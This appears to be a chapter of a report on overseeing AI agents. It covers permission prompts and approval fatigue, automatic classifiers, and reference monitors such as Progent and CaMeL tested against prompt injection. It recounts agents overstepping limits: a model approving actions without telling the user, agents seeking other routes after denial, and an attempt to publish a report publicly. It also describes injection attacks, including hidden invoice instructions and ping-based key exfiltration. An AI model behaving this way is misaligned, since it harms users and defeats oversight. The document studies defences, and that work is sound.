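A developer who chooses "Always" when the agent asks to run a Python command approves every Python program it writes from then on, including one that deletes her files. The permission rule still decides what the agent can run, but human oversight is lost because nobody reviews those commands any more.

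Prompts also differ in how much they show. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* that some agents show little more than "Allow this action?", which leaves the user to guess what they are approving. Others, including Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, display the command, which technical users can judge but most other people can't. Before Claude Code edits a file, it shows which lines will change.

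Even an exact command may reveal little about its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks like a routine installation but runs whatever code the file contains. A developer who hasn't opened the file has no good basis for deciding whether to refuse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle these requests, suggests that prompts should also show whether the user could recover from a mistake. That would at least help developers decide which prompts deserve more time.

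### Twenty-one proposals and five products

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents. Eight of the proposals came from peer-reviewed publications, twelve were preprints and one was an open-source program. Michael and Roesner chose systems that let each user set a policy, because people's needs differ. One traveller may want an agent to send her passport details to a small travel agency, while another may not want it to send them to anyone.

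The review classifies the systems by how they specify, derive and enforce a policy.

| Step | Options, roughly from least to most user control |
|---|---|
| Specification: how the user states the policy | Not at all; in ordinary language; by labelling data as private or public; by choosing from fixed options; by writing structured rules; by writing any program |
| Derivation: how the system gets its internal rules | Without the user's input; a model predicts them from the request; a model translates the user's statement; a fixed procedure translates it; the system uses the user's policy as it stands |
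| Enforcement: how the system detects a violation | It relies on the agent to comply; the tool's maker checks; a model judges the action; a model writes checking code for each request; a model writes the code once, from the policy; ordinary software checks; the user decides each time |

Translating a user's instruction into a rule and enforcing that rule can fail separately. Suppose a user writes that his bank statements must not leave his computer, a model turns this into a rule, and ordinary software checks every tool call against it. If the rule covers only email attachments, the software can enforce it correctly and still let the agent upload the statements to a website.

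The proposals have three main aims. Twelve try to spare the user effort, eleven give policies a formal, precise structure, and twelve enforce policies without leaving the decision to a model. No system achieves all three, but Michael and Roesner think one could, because several achieve two. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

The commercial agents did better on changing permissions but largely failed to meet the other aims. In late May and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner tested each agent under every setting it offered, using small tasks such as drafting and sending an email from a test account.

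| Agent | When it asked | Limits on the user's control |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (chatbot) | By default, for tools marked "Needs approval" | A model sometimes approved actions without telling the user |
| Claude Cowork (desktop) | When it needed access, for example to delete files in a folder | An old session kept its access, and the app had no way to withdraw it |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Before every action that a permission covered | The user could not approve anything in advance |
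| ChatGPT, agent mode | It had no permission settings for its remote browser | The user could neither allow nor block actions there |
| Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) | By default | Optional review by a model applied to all tools in the session or none |

The products tended either to ask very often or to leave the decision to a model that the user could barely observe or control. Claude did both under the same setting. With email drafts set to "Needs approval", it created a draft without asking, and the browser's log showed that it had marked the request as needing no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. An unwanted draft does little harm, but a user who expects the agent to ask has no reason to watch what it does.

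All five products are closed-source, so the review could only infer their internal rules from their behaviour. It covers two companies, and their products change quickly. In late October, for example, Anthropic announced that automatic review would become the default in most Claude apps for individual and team subscribers.

### How often people say yes

Anthropic has published most of the available figures on how people respond to permission prompts. The figures come from the company's own data, mainly on Claude Code, and it benefits commercially if customers can safely let its agents work with less supervision.

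Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve every action automatically in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share exceeds 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

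Anthropic interprets this as growing trust and a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. These users are not necessarily neglecting oversight, since half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds and most may go well.

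But many interruptions have little to do with preventing harm. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The comparison may also exaggerate how much individual users change, because people who distrust the agent are likely to stop using it before their 750th session.

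According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, repeated approval may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. This is approval fatigue, in which people approve requests with little scrutiny because there are so many. Anthropic's later publications support this view. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* states that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate, like the Spanish police's 95% agreement with VioGén, does not by itself prove a lack of scrutiny.

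Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic describes in the same August post. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. If testers refused about 3% of all prompts, as Claude Code's ordinary users do, 5% is hardly better than chance.

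The decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't explain why testers missed more than four-fifths of the dangerous commands early on. Mistakes in the test environment had no consequences for them, and developers may be more careful with their own code. But if the early figure is even roughly right, users who were asked less often would catch more dangerous commands and still miss most of them. To do much better, they would probably also need prompts that explain what a command will do.

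People seem to engage more when they can see what the agent intends to do. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is dangerous, but they must at least have considered it.

Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permissions. By June 2026, about half of the active command-line users had written a rule that allows some commands without asking, and such rules are often broad enough to permit almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 incident reports and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had approved everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt had not shown what the command would do to the files. Some reports fall into both groups.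 The reports don't show how risky automatic approval is, because people file them only when something goes wrong.

Researchers knew about the problem from earlier software. Michael and Roesner draw on studies of privacy settings and security warnings to argue that people who face too many decisions ignore warnings and grant more permissions than they should. One study they cite, by Vance and colleagues, examines how unimportant notifications blur with security warnings, so messages from other programs may be partly why a prompt loses its effect.

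Several of the proposed agent systems copy the "always", "once" and "never" options from phone permissions. But a coding agent may request permission dozens of times a day, whereas a phone app typically requests camera access once. How an agent uses a permanent permission also depends on what it reads later, including text from an attacker. Users are therefore more tempted to grant too much access to agents than to phone apps, and doing so is more dangerous.

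### Sandboxes and automatic review

One way to reduce permission prompts is to run the agent in a sandbox, which limits the damage it can do by confining it to certain files and network addresses. The harness can then let the agent work there without asking the user to approve each command. Anthropic reported in 2025 that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use.

The figure counts interruptions and doesn't measure harm. Wang and colleagues note that approving everything inside a sandbox is safe only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly. Anthropic also says that every new capability needs its own configuration, and that tasks that need access to the network or the rest of the computer break the isolation.

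A model can also review the requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code used to ask before every file change and shell command by default. In March, Anthropic introduced auto mode as an alternative. In this mode, the agent can read files and edit those in its project without review, while a second model, the classifier, judges riskier actions such as shell commands and web requests. Since 14 August, auto mode has been the default in new sessions for individual and team subscribers who had not chosen another setting.

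The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that favours blocking, then takes longer to review whatever it flagged. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of the calls. The explanations therefore can't influence its decision, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach it directly. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in one session, Claude Code returns to asking the user.

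In the experiment with the testers, auto mode blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only 6 that auto mode had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6%.

The classifier did worse on real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic tested it on 52 such cases from its own staff's sessions, and it missed about nine (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In return, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls.

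In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but was wrong about what the user had agreed to. For example, a user's request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't clearly authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, the miss rate on artificial attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%.

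Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users had chosen their own mode, so some of the difference may come from the users or their tasks.

Auto mode is probably better than a tired user, but that is a low standard. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves and describes switching from careful manual review to auto mode as arguably a step backwards. Like any language model, the classifier also can't serve as a reference monitor. (Ordinary software can enforce some policies without asking anyone, but someone has to write them first.)

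### Asking at higher stakes

Under human oversight, the last of the ten principles from the Singapore meeting, people should make decisions at set points that depend on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is, because they can't approve every step of a long task. According to OpenAI, its early browser agent, Operator, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can either ask for a simple confirmation or hand control to a person, who can change the details of the action before it happens.

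Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority names four triggers for human approval in its framework for agents: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits the user has set. For the invoice firm, these might be any payment above €1,000, any deletion of records, the first payment to a new account, and anything else the clerk has asked the agent to leave alone. Unusual behaviour is the hardest trigger to write as a rule because it alone requires a definition of normal behaviour.

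*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) gives an order for applying such rules. The harness first blocks actions on a forbidden list, then allows harmless ones, and asks a person about the rest. As with fail-safe defaults, an unanticipated action doesn't run automatically.

A rough calculation shows why the decision to prompt should depend on the stakes. Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful, *L* the loss if it goes ahead, *h* the chance that the user catches it and *c* the loss from interrupting her. Leaving aside mistaken refusals, a prompt is worthwhile if *p × h × L* is greater than *c*.

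Suppose *p* is 1% and *h* is 17%, the testers' early detection rate. A prompt before a €4,800 payment prevents an expected loss of about €8, while a prompt before deleting a file worth €5 prevents less than one cent. If the agent asks about so many files that *h* falls to 5%, the payment prompt prevents an expected loss of €2.40. Besides taking a few seconds, each unnecessary prompt therefore makes the important ones less effective.

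Agents could avoid most permission prompts by asking for approval only before irreversible actions. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls it sampled from its customers' agents were for irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the calls without seeing the customers' wider systems, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version. The share of irreversible actions could be much higher for an agent that negotiates with suppliers.

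Under graduated autonomy, people relax approval requirements as the agent proves reliable. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose an agent's autonomy deliberately instead of letting it grow automatically with the agent's abilities. It is hard to decide how much proof is enough. If the invoice agent prepares 300 payments without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At 1,000 payments a month, that rate would mean about ten wrong payments each month.

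Someone also has to verify those 300 payments independently. If the manager approved them without looking, her approvals are not evidence that the agent is reliable. A clean record from ordinary work is also weak evidence of how the agent will respond to its first prompt injection.

Anthropic argues that rules forcing people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that regulators should ask whether people can monitor and intervene effectively. The evidence on fatigue supports the first claim. But a company that lets its agent act without users' approval also has to show that those users notice problems in time, and a rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns doesn't show that. Article 14 of the AI Act allows either approach in most cases, although the Spanish guideline usually recommends approval before each action in high-risk systems.

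### Harmless steps that add up

If agents ask for permission only before high-stakes actions, steps that look harmless can still add up to harm, as they did when the invoice agent split one bill into five payments. Suppose the assistant working on the supplier dispute reads the contract, copies the prices into a summary and saves it in a folder that the firm shares with all its suppliers. Reading a contract is routine, and the clerk can delete the summary, so neither action triggers a prompt, but together they reveal the supplier's prices to its competitors.

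*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses this problem and proposes designing approval around consequences. Passi and Singh, who studied agents in a computational biology laboratory, likewise warn in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) that a small mistake can cascade because agents work quickly and across many systems.

Defenders of fewer prompts can reply that asking about every step wouldn't help much, because the clerk would see three harmless requests, one at a time, and would probably pay less attention to each. This is a good argument against returning to constant prompts, but the prices still end up in the shared folder.

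Approving a plan is more promising, because the clerk can see the steps together and may notice where the summary will be sent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, suggests that agents should confirm the goal and scope of a task before they begin. Plan approval works best when the agent can predict its steps. In the supplier dispute the assistant can't, so the clerk would have to either approve a new plan every few minutes or approve one too vague to be useful.

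An automatic reviewer can keep track of more steps than a person. Claude Code's classifier receives all earlier tool calls and treats a chain of commands as a single action. If the agent writes a program and then runs it, the classifier evaluates what the program does. When one agent hands work to another, the classifier checks the instructions and, at the end, what the second agent did.

But a reviewer also needs to know what effect a step has outside the computer. A command to save a file looks the same whether the folder is private or shared. Anthropic ran into this problem with code and now has the classifier check whether the destination is public, private or trusted. The invoice firm could similarly treat a save to the shared folder as a message to every supplier, which would trigger a prompt.

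Users can also watch the agent and interrupt it when something starts to go wrong. This works well for programming because, as Anthropic acknowledges, people can test and review the results before releasing them. It helps the clerk less, because a competitor may have opened the summary before he notices it. He also has to keep watching after he refuses a request because, as *Let the Agent Do It?* observes, agents are designed to look for another route when a user denies permission. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt, but a clerk who has just refused to let the assistant email the prices might not recognise the next request as the same disclosure.

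## Rules enforced by software outside the model

The clerk in the supplier dispute refused to let the assistant email the contract prices, but he might still have let it save them in a folder that every supplier can open. Software could treat both as the same disclosure if it checked each tool call and tracked where the prices came from. Several research groups have built such systems by placing a reference monitor between an agent and its tools. They want the rules to hold even if an attacker gains control of what the model does.

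Most of these groups test their systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks in banking, office work, travel booking and Slack messaging. The benchmark hides an attacker's instructions in the emails, files and web pages that the agent reads. Researchers count both successful attacks and completed tasks, because a monitor that refused every tool call would stop all attacks but be useless.

### Progent: a policy for tool calls

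*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) presents a system that checks every tool call an agent makes against a written policy. Each rule in the policy names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on the details of the call, such as the recipient or the amount. Rules that forbid take precedence over rules that allow, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. By default, the agent then receives an explanation and can try something else. A rule can instead end the task or refer the call to the user.

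Suppose a clerk asks the invoice agent to prepare the payment for invoice 731, which a thief has sent in the name of a real supplier. In hidden text on the invoice, the thief gives his own account number as the supplier's new one and asks the agent to email him the firm's list of suppliers.

Before the agent reads anything from outside, a language model writes a policy from the clerk's request alone. In simplified form, it might contain one rule:

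```
allow read_invoice when number = 731
```

The model can't yet allow a particular payment, because it doesn't know the amount or the account. After the agent has read the invoice, the model proposes a new policy. If the hidden text has fooled it, the proposal might be:

```
allow read_invoice    when number = 731
allow prepare_payment when amount = 4800 and account = [thief's account]
allow send_email      when recipient = [thief's address]
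```

Progent compares the new policy P′ with the current policy P before applying it. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that P allows. If A(P′) ⊆ A(P), the new policy gives the agent no new rights, and Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise P′ is an expansion and needs approval. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical formulas can be true together, makes the comparison by searching for a call that P′ allows and P doesn't. In this example, it finds a payment and an email. Hidden text can fool the model that writes the policy, but it can't influence the solver. Shi and colleagues call this guarantee monotonic confinement, meaning that the agent's rights can't grow between approvals.

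Whoever approves expansions should easily reject the email. The payment is harder to reject because the clerk did ask for one and only the account number is wrong. To avoid relying on the approver, the firm can write a generic policy, which applies to all tasks and can't be overridden by any task policy. If the generic policy forbids payments to accounts outside the verified supplier list, Progent blocks the payment to the thief even if the approver carelessly allows it.

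On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and only 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, 70.3% succeeded without it and 3.9% with it. Shi and colleagues report that the agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. In these tests, the software automatically approved every expansion, to simulate a careless user. Most of the protection on AgentDojo came from the policy that the model wrote before reading any outside material, which by itself reduced the share of successful attacks to 2.5%.

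No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the policies. But Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer who would never allow payments to arbitrary recipients and would reject any attacker's address, so the result doesn't show what a tired manager would do. More encouragingly, only 6% of policy updates were expansions, and a reviewer who sees so few requests is more likely to read them.

The main tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Only 6.8% of the attacks succeeded against the newer Claude Sonnet 4 without Progent, and 0.5% succeeded with it, so the monitor still helped a more resistant model. The researchers excluded two attacks that steer the agent towards a different but real hotel. Progent isn't designed to stop attacks that need only the permissions the task already requires.

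### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

CaMeL keeps the invoice away from the model that chooses the actions. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends it. A privileged model sees the clerk's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts facts from untrusted documents. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

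For the malicious invoice, the program might be:

```
invoice = read_invoice(731)
details = ask_quarantined_model("Find the amount and the account", invoice)
prepare_payment(details.amount, details.account)
```

The request for the supplier list fails because the program sends no email and the quarantined model's output cannot add a step to it. The thief's account number still reaches the program, because the program uses the quarantined model to extract the account number.

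CaMeL therefore adds information flow control, which attaches labels to data, passes them on whenever a program copies or combines the data, and checks them before a sensitive operation. CaMeL's labels record where each value came from and who may read it. The firm can write a policy that allows `prepare_payment` to accept only account numbers from the clerk or the verified supplier list. The thief's number is labeled as coming from the invoice, so the interpreter blocks the call.

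The interpreter would also block payment of a genuine invoice, because that account number comes from an outside document too. To pay genuine suppliers, the program has to look up the account in the verified list, using the supplier name the clerk entered. The amount still comes from the invoice, so the firm has to decide whether to trust it or compare it with a figure from the clerk.

The labels that record who may read a value would help protect the contract prices. If only the firm's staff may read the prices, any summary that contains them carries the same restriction. The interpreter then blocks any attempt to save the summary in a folder open to suppliers, even if nobody recognises that saving it there would disclose the prices.

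This works well as long as the labels stay precise. When a model condenses ten documents into one page, the software can't tell which sentence came from which document, so it has to give the page the restrictions of all ten. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organisations, calls the result label explosion. After a few such steps, nearly all the data the agent handles carries nearly every restriction, and the agent can send hardly any of it to anyone.

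### How many tasks the agents still complete

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with its policies switched off and then on. They also tested Randori, an agent of their own. These are the results with OpenAI's GPT-5.2:

| System | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
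| CaMeL, policies on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| Randori | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |

Separating the two models stopped almost every attack even without policies. In about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attack needs a tool call that the user's task would never include. Adding the policies stopped the one remaining attack, but the agent completed 14 fewer tasks. There were only 16 different tasks, each run three times, so the true drop could be much smaller or larger. Garby and colleagues were also comparing a rival system with their own.

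Nikolaou and colleagues found a similar loss of usefulness across all four groups of AgentDojo tasks. With a small Claude model and no attacks, CaMeL completed 49 of 97 tasks when its policies were enforced. The policies blocked another 26, and the remaining 22 failed because the plan didn't do what the user wanted. A stronger model would probably write better plans, but the policies would still block tasks that require forbidden actions.

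Randori completes more tasks because it permits endorsement, in which a program marks a particular piece of untrusted data as trusted. The model decides what to endorse when it writes the program, before it has seen any outside data. Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task, in which the agent has to read a text file and make whatever payment it specifies. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with his own payment request.

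This case is the same as the malicious invoice, but without the hidden text. Garby and colleagues point out that one of the two attacks that succeeded in CaMeL's original tests was of this kind, and they regard such cases as a limit of information flow control in general. If the user wants the agent to follow a document's instructions, the system can either refuse all such documents or obey some false ones. The verified supplier list avoids this choice only because somebody checked the accounts beforehand, and the first invoice from a new supplier still needs that check.

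Another research system, TACIT, avoids the split between two models by using a programming language whose compiler rejects code that could send confidential data to the wrong place. According to *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), TACIT blocked all but one of the AgentDojo attacks and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL. In that attack, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted reviews in which the attacker had recommended another, and the benchmark counts this as a successful attack.

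Writing the whole program in advance is also harder when the agent has to work through a screen, because the plan has to cover every window that might open. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that plans for operating a computer contained 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with about five calls and four branches on AgentDojo.

### Eleven attacks on commercial agents

Attacks on real products suggest which rules matter most. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, which first appeared in May 2026, examines eleven and asks which established security principles each product violated. Its summary gives these counts, and its descriptions of individual cases add a few more:

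| Principle | Attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | 11 | ChatGPT's Mac app sent users' conversations to an attacker inside image addresses |
| Least privilege | 6 | The coding agent Devin could put its whole file system on the public internet |
| Complete mediation | 3 | An encoded script in a file passed through DeepSeek's chatbot and stole a user's login token |
| Tamper resistance | 2 | The coding agent Amp could edit its own list of permitted commands |
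| Allowing for human error | 2 | ChatGPT's browser agent followed a planted link and copied personal data into an attacker's page |

Control of information flow failed every time, which supports the case for systems like CaMeL. An attack on Claude Code shows how easily a rule about commands can miss a data leak. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but not before running `ping`, which looks up another computer's name and tests whether that computer is reachable. Instructions hidden in a code file made the agent put a secret key into the name, so the lookup sent the key to the attacker.

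The paper treats users, administrators and developers as possible sources of failure. A user may approve a prompt she doesn't understand, an administrator may write a policy that allows too much, and a developer may introduce a bug into the monitor. The paper therefore rejects asking the user to confirm every page a browser agent visits. But several of its proposed defences still rely on human approval, for instance when an agent reads sensitive data or changes its own configuration. The paper offers no evidence that people would judge those requests better than other prompts.

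The paper's count of human errors also seems too low. An attack on Cursor, an AI code editor, worked only because a developer had switched off approvals, but the summary doesn't list it under human error. That category does include an attack in which a web page tricked the agent, not a person, into pasting a malicious command into a terminal.

### What a monitor can enforce in principle

Even a perfect monitor can't enforce every requirement. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider determined which policies a monitor can enforce by watching a program run and halting it. Such a monitor can base its decisions only on what has happened so far, not on what will happen later or what would have happened under other circumstances.

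Schneider showed that a monitor that works by halting a program can enforce only safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. If a run violates a safety property, the violation has occurred by some definite point and nothing later can undo it, so the monitor can halt the program just before that point. No finite run violates a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens, because the good thing could still happen later.

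Five oversight requirements show the difference:

| Requirement | When a violation shows | Class | What a monitor can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment above €5,000 leaves without approval | When the payment leaves | Safety | Block the payment |
| The agent sends nothing outside the firm after reading the contract prices | When it sends a message | Safety | Remember that it read the prices, and block the message |
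| A person answers every appeal against a refusal within 30 days | On day 31 | Safety | Detect the missed deadline, but not make anyone answer |
| The agency eventually corrects every unfair refusal | At no definite point | Liveness | Watch, but never establish a violation |
| Outsiders can't infer the contract prices from the agent's messages | Only in a comparison of several runs | Neither | Enforce a stricter rule instead |

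The 30-day deadline shows that a monitor can't enforce every safety property. It can refuse a payment, but it can't stop time from passing or make a case worker write a letter. Agencies should still prefer a deadline to the word "eventually", because people can at least tell when an agency has missed a deadline. The requirement about unfair refusals has a further problem, since no event in the log marks a refusal as unfair.

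Outsiders can infer the prices only if the agent would have sent different messages had the prices been different, and a single run can't show that. Labels enforce a stricter rule that is supposed to prevent such inferences. Garby and colleagues found a gap in how CaMeL does this. Suppose a program sets a variable to "rich" and changes it to "poor" only if a customer's balance is low. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only when the change happens. If the balance is high, the variable stays public, and the program can email the value "rich" to an attacker. The researchers proved that their own system has no such gaps, apart from what an attacker can learn from whether a program finishes, and they checked the proof by software.

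Checking a program before it runs avoids part of Schneider's limit, because the checker can examine all the paths the program might take. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with CaMeL's plans. Their example is an agent that responds to security alerts and must resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opens. A tool called a model checker searches the plan for a path on which a ticket stays open. If it finds one, the privileged model is given the path and must repair the plan. The method detected all seven faulty plans that the researchers constructed, while a simplified version of CaMeL detected one. The researchers chose faults that CaMeL's policies can't express, so the comparison doesn't measure how often the method would matter in practice.

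This check confirms that the plan contains a step that closes the ticket, but not that the agent investigated the incident properly first. It also can't verify rules that depend on facts the system learns only later, such as who may read a file at that moment. For this reason, six of CaMeL's 28 policies for AgentDojo could not be fully checked in advance.

### Duties and checks during use

Ordinary access control decides once, when the request arrives. Jaehong Park and Ravi Sandhu extended it in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (2004), partly for digital media such as rented films. In usage control, a decision can depend on the rights of the person and the object, duties that someone has to fulfil, and conditions in the surroundings, such as the time of day. The system can check all three before the use begins and while it continues. Use can also change the remaining rights, as when each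 film reduces a customer's prepaid balance.

Each of these ideas has an application in the invoice firm:

- The assistant may read the contract only after the clerk has confirmed which dispute it concerns.
- It may keep reading only while an overseer is signed in, and the system ends its access when she leaves.
- Every payment reduces the amount the agent may still pay that supplier, which would catch a split bill.

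Duties that must be carried out after the data is used are harder to enforce. If the assistant has to delete its copy of the contract within a week, the monitor can't take back the access it has already given. It can refuse further access until the copy is deleted, or delete the copy itself if it controls the storage. Software that can do this has more power than the monitors in Schneider's result, which can only halt a program.

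Tallam applies the same idea to agents, with six responses besides allowing and denying: pausing an action, escalating it to a person, narrowing the agent's rights, modifying the request, deferring it until a condition holds, and rolling back the action. In the clerk's case, narrowing could mean that once the assistant has read the contract prices, it can still email colleagues but not suppliers. Tallam has tested the part of the software that makes these decisions, but not the whole system with a live agent.

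### Who writes the policy

All these systems enforce the policy they receive, including its mistakes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that the developer of a phone app can list the permissions it needs, but nobody can do this for a general assistant, because its tasks come from its users. An administrator who writes one policy for all tasks has to either allow nearly everything or block much of the useful work.

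Users don't always set good policy. In one test by Nikolaou and colleagues, the user told the security agent that a colleague suspected a computer was infected and that time was short, and instructed it to disconnect the machine without approval. The model wrote a plan to do so, but the checker rejected it because the organisation's fixed rules required approval whatever the user asked for.

Letting a model write the policy saves the most work. Shi and colleagues tested several models as policy writers, and fewer than 5% of attacks succeeded with any of them. But the solver only compares a new policy with the old one, so if the first policy allows too much, every later policy can too without triggering an approval. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because people make errors when they write policies by hand and because updates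 depend on a model filtering out malicious instructions. The solver reduces the danger in updates, provided that someone reviews any expansion of permissions.

Nikolaou and colleagues give the model less freedom. The model reads the user's request and chooses from ten kinds of rule, such as "B only after A" or "A must eventually lead to B". Ordinary software then fills in the formula and rejects any rule that mentions an unknown tool. This prevents meaningless rules, but the model can still choose the wrong one.

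Ideally, someone would prove that a formal policy means the same as the instruction behind it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* defines this as the two agreeing on every decision in every situation the system can reach. Nobody can check this directly, because ordinary language is ambiguous. If the firm's instruction is "don't share sensitive information with suppliers", a formal rule needs a list of what is sensitive. The contract prices clearly belong on it, but a list written in advance will probably miss a delivery date that is harmless in June and reveals a planned strike-breaking order in July.

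Judgements about what is unfair, suspicious or harmful are hard to write as formal rules for the same reason. The firm can replace some of them with factual checks, such as whether an account is on the verified list. It makes sense for the finance department to write the few rules that must always hold, a model to write narrower rules for each task, and a person to decide the cases the rules don't cover.

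### Limits on access and limits on autonomy

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that long-standing security principles are the right foundation for securing agents, although applying them requires new research. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) argues that least privilege is insufficient because agents can combine their rights. An agent with no access to salary records may be able to approve someone else's access, or to influence another agent that has rights it lacks. Parisel proposes judging each agent by everything it could bring about through the agents it can influence, and calls the goal of limiting this "least autonomy".

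The method arranges an organisation's resources in a tree, with the whole firm at depth 0, departments at depth 1 and so on. The distance between actions on two different resources is

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1),

where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both, and F is a factor from 1 to 2 that increases with sensitivity. One agent counts as influencing another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages, and if the greatest distance between the relevant actions reaches a threshold that the firm has chosen.

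Suppose the invoice agent writes notes in a finance folder. A purchasing agent reads those notes and the purchasing department's contracts, and can edit the verified supplier list. Only the firm as a whole contains both departments, so D is 0. If F is 1.5, the distance is 0.75. With a threshold of 0.5, the invoice agent counts as influencing the purchasing agent. Its effective autonomy therefore includes editing the list that is supposed to protect the firm from it, which a review of its own rights would not have shown.

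If all these files belonged to finance, D would be at least 1 and the distance at most 0.25. The method would then report no influence, although a thief could use the same route. Parisel acknowledges that the distance measures how far apart resources are in the organisation, not how serious an action is, and leaves local cases to ordinary access control. Fraud between two agents in one finance department seems too important to leave out, so a firm would need a lower threshold there.

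Combinations of rights are also an old concern. Separation of duty exists because two rights that are harmless separately can let one person commit fraud, and Saltzer and Schroeder asked who can change who has access. If the invoice agent's notes carried a label showing that they came from an outside invoice, information flow control could stop the purchasing agent from using them to change the supplier list. Parisel's method finds the route before anyone deploys the agents, and labels can block it while the agents run. A firm could sensibly use both and keep the old principles.

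Those principles are less helpful for deciding how much an agent should decide alone. The assistant needs the right to accept an offer to settle the dispute with the paper supplier, so least privilege allows it. The assistant could then accept a poor offer and lose the firm €3,000 without exceeding its rights or leaking any data. The firm might prefer to let it negotiate but have the clerk accept any offer, or to let it accept offers only up to €500. A monitor can enforce either rule, but the firm has to choose between them by deciding which losses an agent may cause without asking anyone.

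## Stopping an AI agent

Limiting the offers the assistant may accept reduces the possible loss from one bad decision. If the assistant keeps making bad decisions, the overseer has to stop it. Article 14 of the AI Act requires a means of stopping high-risk systems, and the right to use that means is easy to represent in an access matrix. But "stop" can mean four different things.

Suppose the assistant in the supplier dispute starts sending unapproved offers to the paper supplier, and the overseer presses stop at 12:00. By then the assistant has cancelled next month's paper order, obtained a one-hour token for the supplier's ordering portal at 11:50, started a helper agent that compares delivery notes, and scheduled another offer to be emailed at 15:00.

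| Meaning of "stop" | What it achieves | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| End the agent's process | The model makes no new tool calls | A call already under way finishes, and the helper keeps working |
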